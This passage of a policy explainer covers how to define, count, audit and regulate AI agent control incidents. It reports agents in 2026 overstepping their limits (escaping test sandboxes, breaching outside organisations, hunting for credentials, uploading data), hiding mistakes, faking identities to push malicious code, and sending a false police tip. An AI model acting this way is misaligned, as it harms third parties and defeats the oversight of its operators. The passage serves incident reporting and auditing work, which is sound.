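4. Estimate how many events it missed.

### Defining and grading an incident

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition of a "control incident". An agent causes one if it takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for events that caused or could have caused harm, so a company that used their definition could report more incidents from the same records.

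The agencies exclude actions that an operator or an attacker told the agent to take. If a customer gives an agent a stolen password and tells it to log in, the developer's team counts a breach, but this is not a control incident under the federal definition. The team should record who gave the instruction so that others can sort its figures by either definition.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than breaches. If the team records 400 in a month, it knows their underlying rate to within about 10 per cent, while two breaches would give only a very rough estimate of the breach rate. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that near misses can reveal which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. But a count of blocked attempts mainly measures how often agents attempt actions that the gateway should block, so it would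 barely change if the gateway started letting two of the 400 through.

The agencies tell organisations to score the severity of incidents but leave a common scale to future work. The developer could use this one:

| Grade | What the team can observe |
| --- | --- |
| Near miss | An agent tried to gain access and failed |
| Minor | It read data or ran a command, but copied and changed nothing |
| Moderate | It copied or changed data, none of it personal |
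| Serious | It exposed personal records or interrupted an essential service |

A scale based only on actual harm can understate how serious an event was. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it warned that several cases had come close to causing harm. The team should give each event a second grade based on what would have happened if one more safeguard had failed.

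### The missing denominator

If reported harms from AI double in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, or people may be using them twice as much. Better detection or more diligent reporting could also explain the increase. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that nobody can tell which of these explanations is right without a denominator, meaning the number of opportunities for harm.

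Companies record how far their self-driving cars travel, so crashes can be counted per mile. A fleet with 30 crashes in 10 million miles has fewer crashes but a higher crash rate than a fleet with 40 crashes in 20 million miles.

Most other uses of AI have no agreed unit for calculating an incident rate. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of fake files or the number of people who see them, and nobody keeps a register of either. In recruitment, the denominator is the number of hiring decisions that AI influences, which employers don't have to disclose.

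Hospitals have several possible units, and the choice changes the result. Suppose that AI contributes to harming five patients in a year:

| Denominator | Amount in the year | Harms per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs of the AI system, seen or unseen | 10 million | 0.5 |
| Recommendations that a clinician responded to | 100,000 | 50 |
| Patient visits in which the AI was active | 20,000 | 250 |

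Santoro does not outright prefer any of these, but he notes that hospitals could count the recommendations if their records flagged them. Even then, the rate would not show that AI caused the harm. To show that, researchers would have to compare these patients with similar patients treated without AI.

The developer can count tasks, but it has to record exposure separately for each kind of task. Suppose 50,000 of the million tasks are code repairs, and both of a month's breaches happen in those. The breach rate for code repair is then 40 per million repairs. If customers order twice as many repairs the next month, the developer should expect about four breaches even though the agents are no worse.

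Some agents run without anyone counting their tasks or incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. A company that hosts agents can total their tasks from its own logs, but someone who runs a downloaded agent at home usually doesn't report to anyone.

### The agent incidents of 2026

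Between July and October 2026, two companies and a government institute published a series of reports about agents doing things their operators did not intend, mostly during testing or training.

| Published | By | What it reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Models left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three incidents, in six of 141,006 test runs, with unauthorised access to three organisations |
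| August | AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 test runs |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January |
| 16 September | OpenAI | Six further incidents, including hidden mistakes, a search for other people's credentials and uploads to public sites |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Four categories of unintended action in tests and internal use |

Meta had also disclosed testing incidents by the time of the White House accord, as Mascellino noted.

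The reports differ in how much they disclose. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names the models involved and gives a day-by-day account of the company's response, but does not name the three organisations. Anthropic withheld more from its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), partly because the organisations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. AISI published a technical report alongside its summary. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach its most severe event of this kind and said the models had accessed limited private data.

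### Why the disclosures cannot be compared

AISI's 10 affected runs out of 122 come to about 82,000 per million, and Anthropic's six out of 141,006 come to about 43 per million. These rates don't show that agents are 1,900 times more dangerous in AISI's hands, because the two organizations counted incidents under different conditions. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and set a single hard challenge. Anthropic searched a large collection of its cybersecurity tests for runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

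The overall rate also depends on which models are tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. Those 17 occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 runs. If AISI had tested Mythos 5 less often, the overall rate would probably have been lower.

Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time. Anthropic's first search missed a set of test records, which the company found in August and which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,600, even though Anthropic had found one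 more incident, because the wider search included many records with little or no opportunity for a break-in.

The organisations also count different things. Anthropic's July report covers three incidents, one for each test scenario, but four of the six runs hit the same organisation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a single entry in a public log of AI incidents, covers all three. The same events can therefore be counted as one, three or six incidents, depending on whether the count is of log entries, test scenarios or runs. AISI counts actions and cautions that its 19 were not separate incidents, since most came from one agent's sustained effort.

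Dates cause a similar problem, because an incident has at least three: when it happened, when somebody noticed it, and when the people affected found out. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A chart would show this incident in July or October, depending on whether it used the date of occurrence or disclosure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes six reports of behaviour observed in the previous six months, whereas Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed that incident long after it happened.

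Finally, an outsider cannot assume that a company that reports no incidents has had none. Before OpenAI published its six reports, outside researchers and Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over part of a German wiki. Two anonymous people told Reuters that the company had known for weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

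### OpenAI's proposal for common measurements

OpenAI's framework of 16 September sets some rules for the company's own reports. Any employee can flag a case, and anyone who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. Fried and Sabin report that the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties, which would include most serious intrusions, will generally take longer. The firm deadlines therefore apply mainly to cases that matter less to outsiders.

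Five days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols across countries. According to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026), the company wants shared ways to classify incidents and to track, report and respond to misaligned behaviour. These would cover incidents both in testing and after release. National AI safety institutes would help set the standards, working through the US Commerce Department's AI centre. The proposal came as the United States and China were discussing whether to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

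OpenAI has an interest in common rules for classifying incidents, because a company that discloses a lot can look worse than a rival that discloses little. The proposal is still sound on this point, since common rules would remove that disadvantage. But AISI's incident rate would not be comparable with Anthropic's unless the rules also set a common unit of exposure and required each organisation to estimate how many incidents it had missed.

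The US government is working on its own reporting process. Hoefer writes that the White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that it put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing the process. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, listed evidence collection and sharing incident information among the subjects that need more work.

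### Two incidents in a million tasks

The developer now has software read the records of all one million tasks in a month and pass anything suspicious to its reviewers. The reviewers confirm two breaches. One agent used a password that nobody had given it for the task, and another read a customer's payroll when it had permission to read only the invoices.

At the same underlying rate, another month could easily bring no breaches or five. If breaches are rare and independent, the chance of seeing exactly k of them when the expected number is μ follows the Poisson distribution:

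P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

The team looks for the values of μ that would make its result surprising. If μ were 7.2, a month with two breaches or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. If μ were 0.24, a month with two or more would be equally unusual. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 0.2 to 7 breaches per million tasks. (The corresponding bound for a test with two breaches was 6.3, because that calculation put the whole 5 per cent on one side.)

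The developer's limit of one breach per million tasks lies inside the interval, so this month's count doesn't show whether the developer complies. If breaches continued at the same pace for six months, the total would be 12 in six million tasks. The interval would then be about 1.03 to 3.5 per million, with its lower end just above the limit.

These figures cover only the breaches that somebody found. Suppose the software and the reviewers together catch the same share of each kind as the reviewers caught among the 60 staged cases. The team divides each count, and each end of its interval, by that share:

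| Way in | Breaches found | Share of staged cases found | Estimated true number | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlisted addresses | 0 | 19 of 20 | 0 | 0 to 3.9 |
| Misused passwords | 1 | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 0.03 to 7.4 |
| Misuse of permitted systems | 1 | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 0.08 to 19 |

The best estimate rises from 2 breaches to 4.7, mostly because of the payroll case. The intervals are wide but still too narrow, because finding 6 of 20 staged cases is compatible with any true detection rate from 12 to 54 per cent.

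The team can check the estimate by a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose that over a year the reviewers find 12 breaches and the owners of outside systems independently report 8, of which 4 are on both lists. The reviewers found half of the owners' cases, so they probably found half of all cases, and the total is about 24:

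12 × 8 / 4 = 24

The estimate is too low if both groups tend to notice the same obvious breaches. It also requires owners to notice some breaches. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in its July report, neither of the two it could reach had detected the intrusion.

### When the count goes up

Suppose the agents cause 20 breaches in one month and 10 in the next. Between the two months, the developer installs a better monitor, which raises the share of breaches caught from 30 to 90 per cent. The reported count rises from 6 to 9, although the true number falls by half. A regulator that looked only at the reported count would punish the developer despite the improvement.

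Something similar happened across the industry in 2026. Matias and Zhang recount that after the Hugging Face breach, developers looked for similar incidents and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic's fourth incident happened before the other three but became public after them. A chart of disclosures would show a sudden surge from July, partly because developers were searching more.

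The developer can separate the two effects by running the new monitor on the old month's records. It would find about 18 breaches there, compared with 9 in the new month, which would make the improvement obvious. This works only if the developer has kept the records. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that regulators specify which data companies must preserve.

A standard can also limit the estimated total number of breaches instead of the number found. A developer that catches only 30 per cent of breaches then has to multiply its count by 3.3, so poor monitoring no longer makes it look safe.

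### How aviation got people to report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA because it could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

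A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a description with a detachable strip bearing their name. NASA's analysts can phone the pilot with questions before they date-stamp the strip and send it back. They remove identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database. If the FAA later finds a violation, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who can show they reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

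AI companies have a similar reason to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what engineers knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbour, which would promise leniency for early and honest reports. It also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

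Aviation's practice of offering leniency in exchange for reports would need some changes to work for AI. It protects individuals who made a mistake, whereas an AI company may have chosen the weak safeguard that failed, and leniency for the company could leave the victims without a remedy. A standard could protect the engineer who reports a near miss, and spare the company a fine if it reports within ten days and repairs the fault. Neither protection should cover a breach that the company concealed.

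The developer also can't calculate its breach rate from confidential reports. NASA warns users of its database that the reports are voluntary and do not show how common a problem is, since pilots may file more reports about a subject they are already discussing. The developer should use near-miss reports to learn how its safeguards fail, and estimate its breach rate from the records of all its tasks.

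## Auditing a developer against the standard

The developer's own staff produced its test results, safety case and count of breaches. A hospital whose records the agents might reach has no particular reason to trust that evidence, so the standard also needs an outside auditor. Because there is no agreed metric for safety, that auditor mostly checks controls.

### From a control's existence to its effect

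One of the developer's controls limits what agents can reach. Before an agent starts a new kind of job, a member of staff checks that it has only the passwords and files the job needs, and records what access it got. An auditor can ask four things about this control:

| Question | How the auditor finds out | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it exist? | Watches staff set up a job | Very little, on that day |
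| Does its design suit its purpose? | Compares the ways an agent could get a password with what the check covers | Ways that nobody thought of |
| Did it operate over a period? | Examines a random sample of records | Faults in the records outside the sample |
| Did it reduce harm? | Compares breaches with and without it | Usually almost everything |

The auditor can be less confident of each answer than of the one before it. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the check exists, but has to use judgement to assess its design. For example, the check does not cover a password that an agent finds in a customer file it has permission to read.

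To see whether the control operated, the auditor picks 60 of the last six months' 12,000 access records at random and finds no fault in any of them. The method behind the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p, the share of all the records that are faulty:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Up to 4.9 per cent of the records could therefore be faulty, which is about 580 jobs in which an agent had access it did not need. One faulty record in the sample would have raised the bound to 7.7 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, the auditor would have to examine about 300 records and find no faults. If the developer changed its procedure halfway through the period, only about 30 of the 60 records describe the current procedure, for which the bound is 9.5 per cent.

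A random sample can also miss the records that matter most. If 12 of the 12,000 jobs gave an agent a password to a hospital's systems, a sample of 60 would include none of them about 94 per cent of the time. The auditor should examine all 12 in addition to the sample.

Showing that the control reduces harm is much harder. Suppose it halves breaches, from two per million tasks to one. The developer could apply it to half its tasks and compare the two halves. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 46 million tasks, which is nearly four years' worth. It would also have to leave half its customers' passwords exposed in the meantime. Staged attempts are quicker, but they show only what the control does in a test.

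Accountants already separate some of these questions. A SOC 2 examination covers a company's controls over data. A type 1 report assesses the design of those controls on a given date, and a type 2 report also assesses their operation over several months. Desai describes a new offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Frequent retesting suits agents because their models and tools may change several times a year. The White House accord goes no further than the third question, whether controls are "operating as intended".

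### California's self-written frameworks

California's SB 53 lets companies set their own requirements. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including protecting models from theft, responding to incidents and managing the risks of models used internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

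The state then receives evidence by several routes:

- When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and reports how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
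- Employees whose job is to manage such risks may report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up the thinking behind this as "trust but verify". The law relies more on trust than on verification. It doesn't require an audit, and a company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death or injury, so an agent quietly copying a database would rarely count as one. Ziosi and her co-authors think California still needs to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

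Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, since breaking its own framework is a violation. But this also rewards vagueness, because a company that fails to test a model for hacking ability breaks the law only if it had promised to run the test. The main protection against a weak framework is that anyone can read it and complain.

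Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have appropriate experience and access to all the necessary material, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

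These audits will test whether a company did what it promised, which California mostly has to learn from the company or its staff. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks each company against that company's own standards, so the audits will not test whether the promises were any good.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

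Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write common requirements through their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) revealed the plan on 24 September. The companies are modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, people from the industry write FINRA's rules, inspect firms and expel those that misbehave, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises them and reviews their rules.

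Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July. Independent experts would review models, industry would pay, and the federal government would oversee the arrangement, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

The companies' current plan has no government overseer. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft White House order for a supervised body failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account of The Information's reporting, by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first. They want the authority to:

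- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set the qualifications for independent auditors

In late September the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. They had not explained how it would enforce its rules, and the working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself, which the Commerce Department's AI centre already does. Membership was also undecided, though 李 reports that the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

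### The case for and against self-regulation

Speed is one reason to let the industry regulate itself. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rule-making. An article in Lawfare argues that competition gives each company a reason to cut corners unless a common rule binds them all, because a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

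Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, as a critic of it. Some people in the industry worry that the authority could write rules that suit its founders and shut out competitors, especially open-source developers. One person who had worked with an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, doubted that such bodies solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to respond to public worry.

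Many of the best-known endorsements are for plans that differ from the current one. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal, which included federal oversight. Mark Thomas, who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, also wanted the government to supervise it, as he recounts in Lawfare. Thomas (2026) dates the idea's spread through the industry from June.

Supervision matters because FINRA can put a firm out of business by expelling it, since brokers generally have to be members to deal with the American public. An AI company that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models. The companies being audited would also decide who is qualified to audit them, so the authority would be a poor judge of whether one of its founders had passed. It could still be useful for technical work that depends more on agreement than on enforcement, such as writing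 a common definition of an incident.

### A clearing house that assigns auditors

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would decide which auditor examines which company. It would also accredit auditors against minimum standards and collect fees from AI companies that opt in, using the money to help pay for a supply of accredited auditors.

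| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who decides which auditors qualify | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The company | Nobody | None |
| California's SB 53 | No audit required | No audit required | Fines for breaking other duties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | State law, in general terms | Fines, with audits from 2028 |
| Standards Authority | Not known | The authority | None so far |
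| Clearing house | The clearing house | The clearing house | Needs legislation; companies opt in |

Pollution auditing provides good evidence that assigning auditors helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

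The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the assignment achieved by itself. The repeat measurements also depended on having something to measure. A second auditor can re-examine the 60 access records and catch a colleague who only pretended to read them, but nobody can repeat a measurement of "safety" in the same way. A clearing house would therefore help more in answering the first three questions about a control than the last.

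Garcia and Siegel Singh worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and see this as a reason to have accredited private auditors do the work under federal oversight. But their clearing house would also be a federal body, so an administration that wanted to favour a company could pressure whoever assigns its auditor. Random assignment from the accredited list would make that harder. The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness, because a company has less reason to join the more it has to hide.

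### Grading by a panel

Experts can also grade companies without an agreed measure. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The index's seven reviewers were the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, the governance researcher Robert Trager, Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

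The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. The reviewers graded each company in the domains they knew about, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The grading sheets described absolute levels of performance, but each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

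| Domain | Indicators | An example | Best grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether thresholds are measurable | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable AI | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B |
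| Information sharing | 10 | Reporting of serious incidents | B+ |

Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can calculate how far they agreed. A company's average of 2.0 could come from seven reviewers who all gave it a C, or from a panel split between As and Fs. Small differences in opinion can also change a published grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at C+. Even if all seven reviewers had graded every domain, three of them could have closed that gap if each had raised one grade by one step. The institute could publish the grades without reviewers' names, or at least publish Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement,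 for each domain.

The index also doesn't clearly separate safety from openness. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that, because its evidence is mostly public, it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. One indicator is whether a company completed the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. These two indicators reflect a company's attitude to the institute's work more than its safety controls.

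A panel can still compare things that no single metric covers, and its written criticisms are often more useful than its grades. The reviewers observed, for instance, that xAI had no procedure linking its risk thresholds to decisions about release. Anyone with the published framework can check for this design gap, but checking whether a company's controls worked last month requires access to its records.

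### Recognising an empty audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from the research organisation GovAI, defines such an audit by its "deep, secure access to non-public information". It calls for auditors to examine how companies use models internally and make decisions about safety, as well as the products they sell. This means the developer has to let the auditor read the original logs, talk to reviewers without their managers present and draw the sample. The 4.9 per cent bound is not valid if the developer picks the 60 records. The auditor should also be able to plant staged breaches without warning the team.

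An audit firm that earns half its income from one developer is not independent of it, even if the firm holds no shares in the developer. The institute's survey therefore includes questions for companies about their evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on them. Competition between auditors can do similar damage. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Like Desai, he has a commercial interest in such rules, but the problem is real because a company can buy the cheaper audit if both kinds satisfy the accord.

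Competent auditors are scarce partly because the work needs the skills of two professions. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test controls and weigh evidence. Neither background covers every part of an audit. Independent firms were still a relatively small part of the British market in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). An accrediting body could test applicants directly by giving them records with known faults and counting how many they find.

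A reader who sees only the final report can look for several warning signs:

- The scope leaves out a major hazard. Desai warns that customers may take a favourable report on a narrow question for approval of the whole system.
- The firm helped to design the controls it examined.
- The report gives an opinion but no sample size, or does not explain who chose the sample.
- The auditor saw summaries and policies but no original records.
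- Results cluster just inside the limit, as they did in Gujarat.
- The firm has never reported a serious fault at any client.

None of these proves that an audit is worthless, and a good firm may have had a run of well-managed clients. But an auditor could easily commit the first here. The auditor could examine the gateway and the access records, find both in order, and truthfully report that the developer's controls operated throughout the period. Unless the auditor also reported that the developer has no tested control against agents that misuse systems they are allowed to reach, a hospital that gives those agents access to its records would learn nothing about how it is most likely to lose those records.

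## Applying the standard to systems already in use

When the committee wrote its standard, the developer had already trained its model, and agents running on it were doing a million tasks a month. The developer can still put a gateway in front of the finished model, but it can't go back and record decisions its training team made last year. The committee therefore has to decide which requirements apply to agents already in use, and from when.

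### What a finished model can still meet

| Requirement | Can an existing model meet it? | Possible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send all agent traffic through a gateway that logs it | Yes | Not needed |
| Give agents only the passwords and files their tasks need | Yes | Not needed |
| Run staged tests on the version in use | Yes | Not needed |
| Have reviewers check a sample of task records | Yes, if the developer keeps records | Not needed |
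| Report confirmed breaches | Yes, but past ones only if the logs survive | Reports from the owners of outside systems |
| List the sources of the training data | Only if someone kept a list | A partial list that states its gaps, and tests for material that should not be there |
| Record why the training team changed a reward or overrode an alert | Only if someone wrote it down at the time | Tests for behaviour that those decisions could have caused |
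| Have a colleague challenge the safety case before training continues | No | The same challenge to a safety case for the finished model |

Staff can reconstruct a missing record from memory, but their account may be biased because they already know how the model turned out and what the auditor hopes to read. Tests of the finished model are usually better evidence, although a positive result proves more than a negative one. If a tester gets the model to output a long stolen password, the training data almost certainly contained it, but the password may have been there even if the tester fails.

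### Exemptions, deadlines, changes and substitutes

Exempting older systems spares companies from documenting models they will retire next year and lets them rely on the rules under which they launched. But an exemption leaves any danger from those systems in place, and it gives companies that hear of a coming standard a reason to launch before it takes effect.

A compliance deadline removes that advantage. It works for requirements a developer can meet later, such as adding a gateway. But if the standard requires records that nobody kept, the developer can't comply and would in effect have to withdraw the model.

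The committee could instead apply the standard to an old system only when the developer changes it. The developer then does the compliance work while its engineers are already working on the system. However, this makes every improvement more expensive, including repairs, so some developers will leave faults unrepaired.

Accepting substitute evidence lets useful systems keep running, but an auditor has to judge whether that evidence is good enough, and a lenient one could in effect exempt systems from the standard.

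The committee doesn't have to choose one of these for the whole standard. Aviation regulators have long combined them.

### Old designs and new orders in aviation

An airliner's design generally has to meet the rules in force when its maker applied for approval. Later design rules mostly do not apply to it, so airlines can keep flying aircraft that would fail today's requirements. If the maker changes the design significantly, US rules require the changed parts, and any others the change affects, to meet newer requirements unless this would be impractical or add little safety.

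Exempting modified designs from some current rules gives manufacturers a reason to modify an old design instead of creating a new one. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, first approved Boeing's 737 in 1967, and it approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as a change to that design. It let the MAX keep an older arrangement of cockpit alerts that did not fully meet the current rule.

Regulators can also issue airworthiness directives for aircraft already flying. A regulator issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. The directive specifies which aircraft it covers, what their operators must inspect or repair, and by when. An operator who misses the deadline may not fly the aircraft, even though the design met every rule when the regulator approved it.

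How well a directive works depends on how well the regulator has diagnosed the problem. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA gave operators three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The order did not require changes to the software, and a second MAX crashed in March 2019. In November 2020, a new directive required software changes, among other things, before the aircraft could carry passengers again.

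An AI standard could divide its requirements in the same way. Rules about training would apply to new models, while access limits, monitoring and urgent repairs would apply to every system in use.

### What the EU decided

The EU's AI Act combines all of these approaches. Most of its current rules for existing systems come from a later amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the rule for general-purpose models comes from the original Act.

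| Already on the market | What the Act requires | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems | Compliance only if the design changes significantly after the date | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance even without a change | 2 August 2030 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, if on the market before 2 August 2026 | Marking of the output as AI-generated | 2 December 2026 |
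| General-purpose models, if on the market before 2 August 2025 | Compliance with the rules for such models | 2 August 2027 |
| Systems covered by the new bans on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | An end to the banned practice, with no exemption for age | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not require providers of older general-purpose models to retrain them, or to supply information about training data if that information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. Providers must disclose and justify any such gap.

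The exemption for high-risk systems applies by type and model. If a company has lawfully sold one unit before the date, it can keep selling identical units without extra certification. This makes sense for a machine with an AI component. But for software that the provider runs on its own servers, a sale to one early customer could extend the exemption to thousands of later ones.

The exemption ends when a system's design undergoes a "significant change". A recital in the original Act equates this with a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. An older system may never have had one, so there may be no record of which changes its provider had planned.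 The provider will have to make the first judgement about whether its own change counts.

### Why the dates moved

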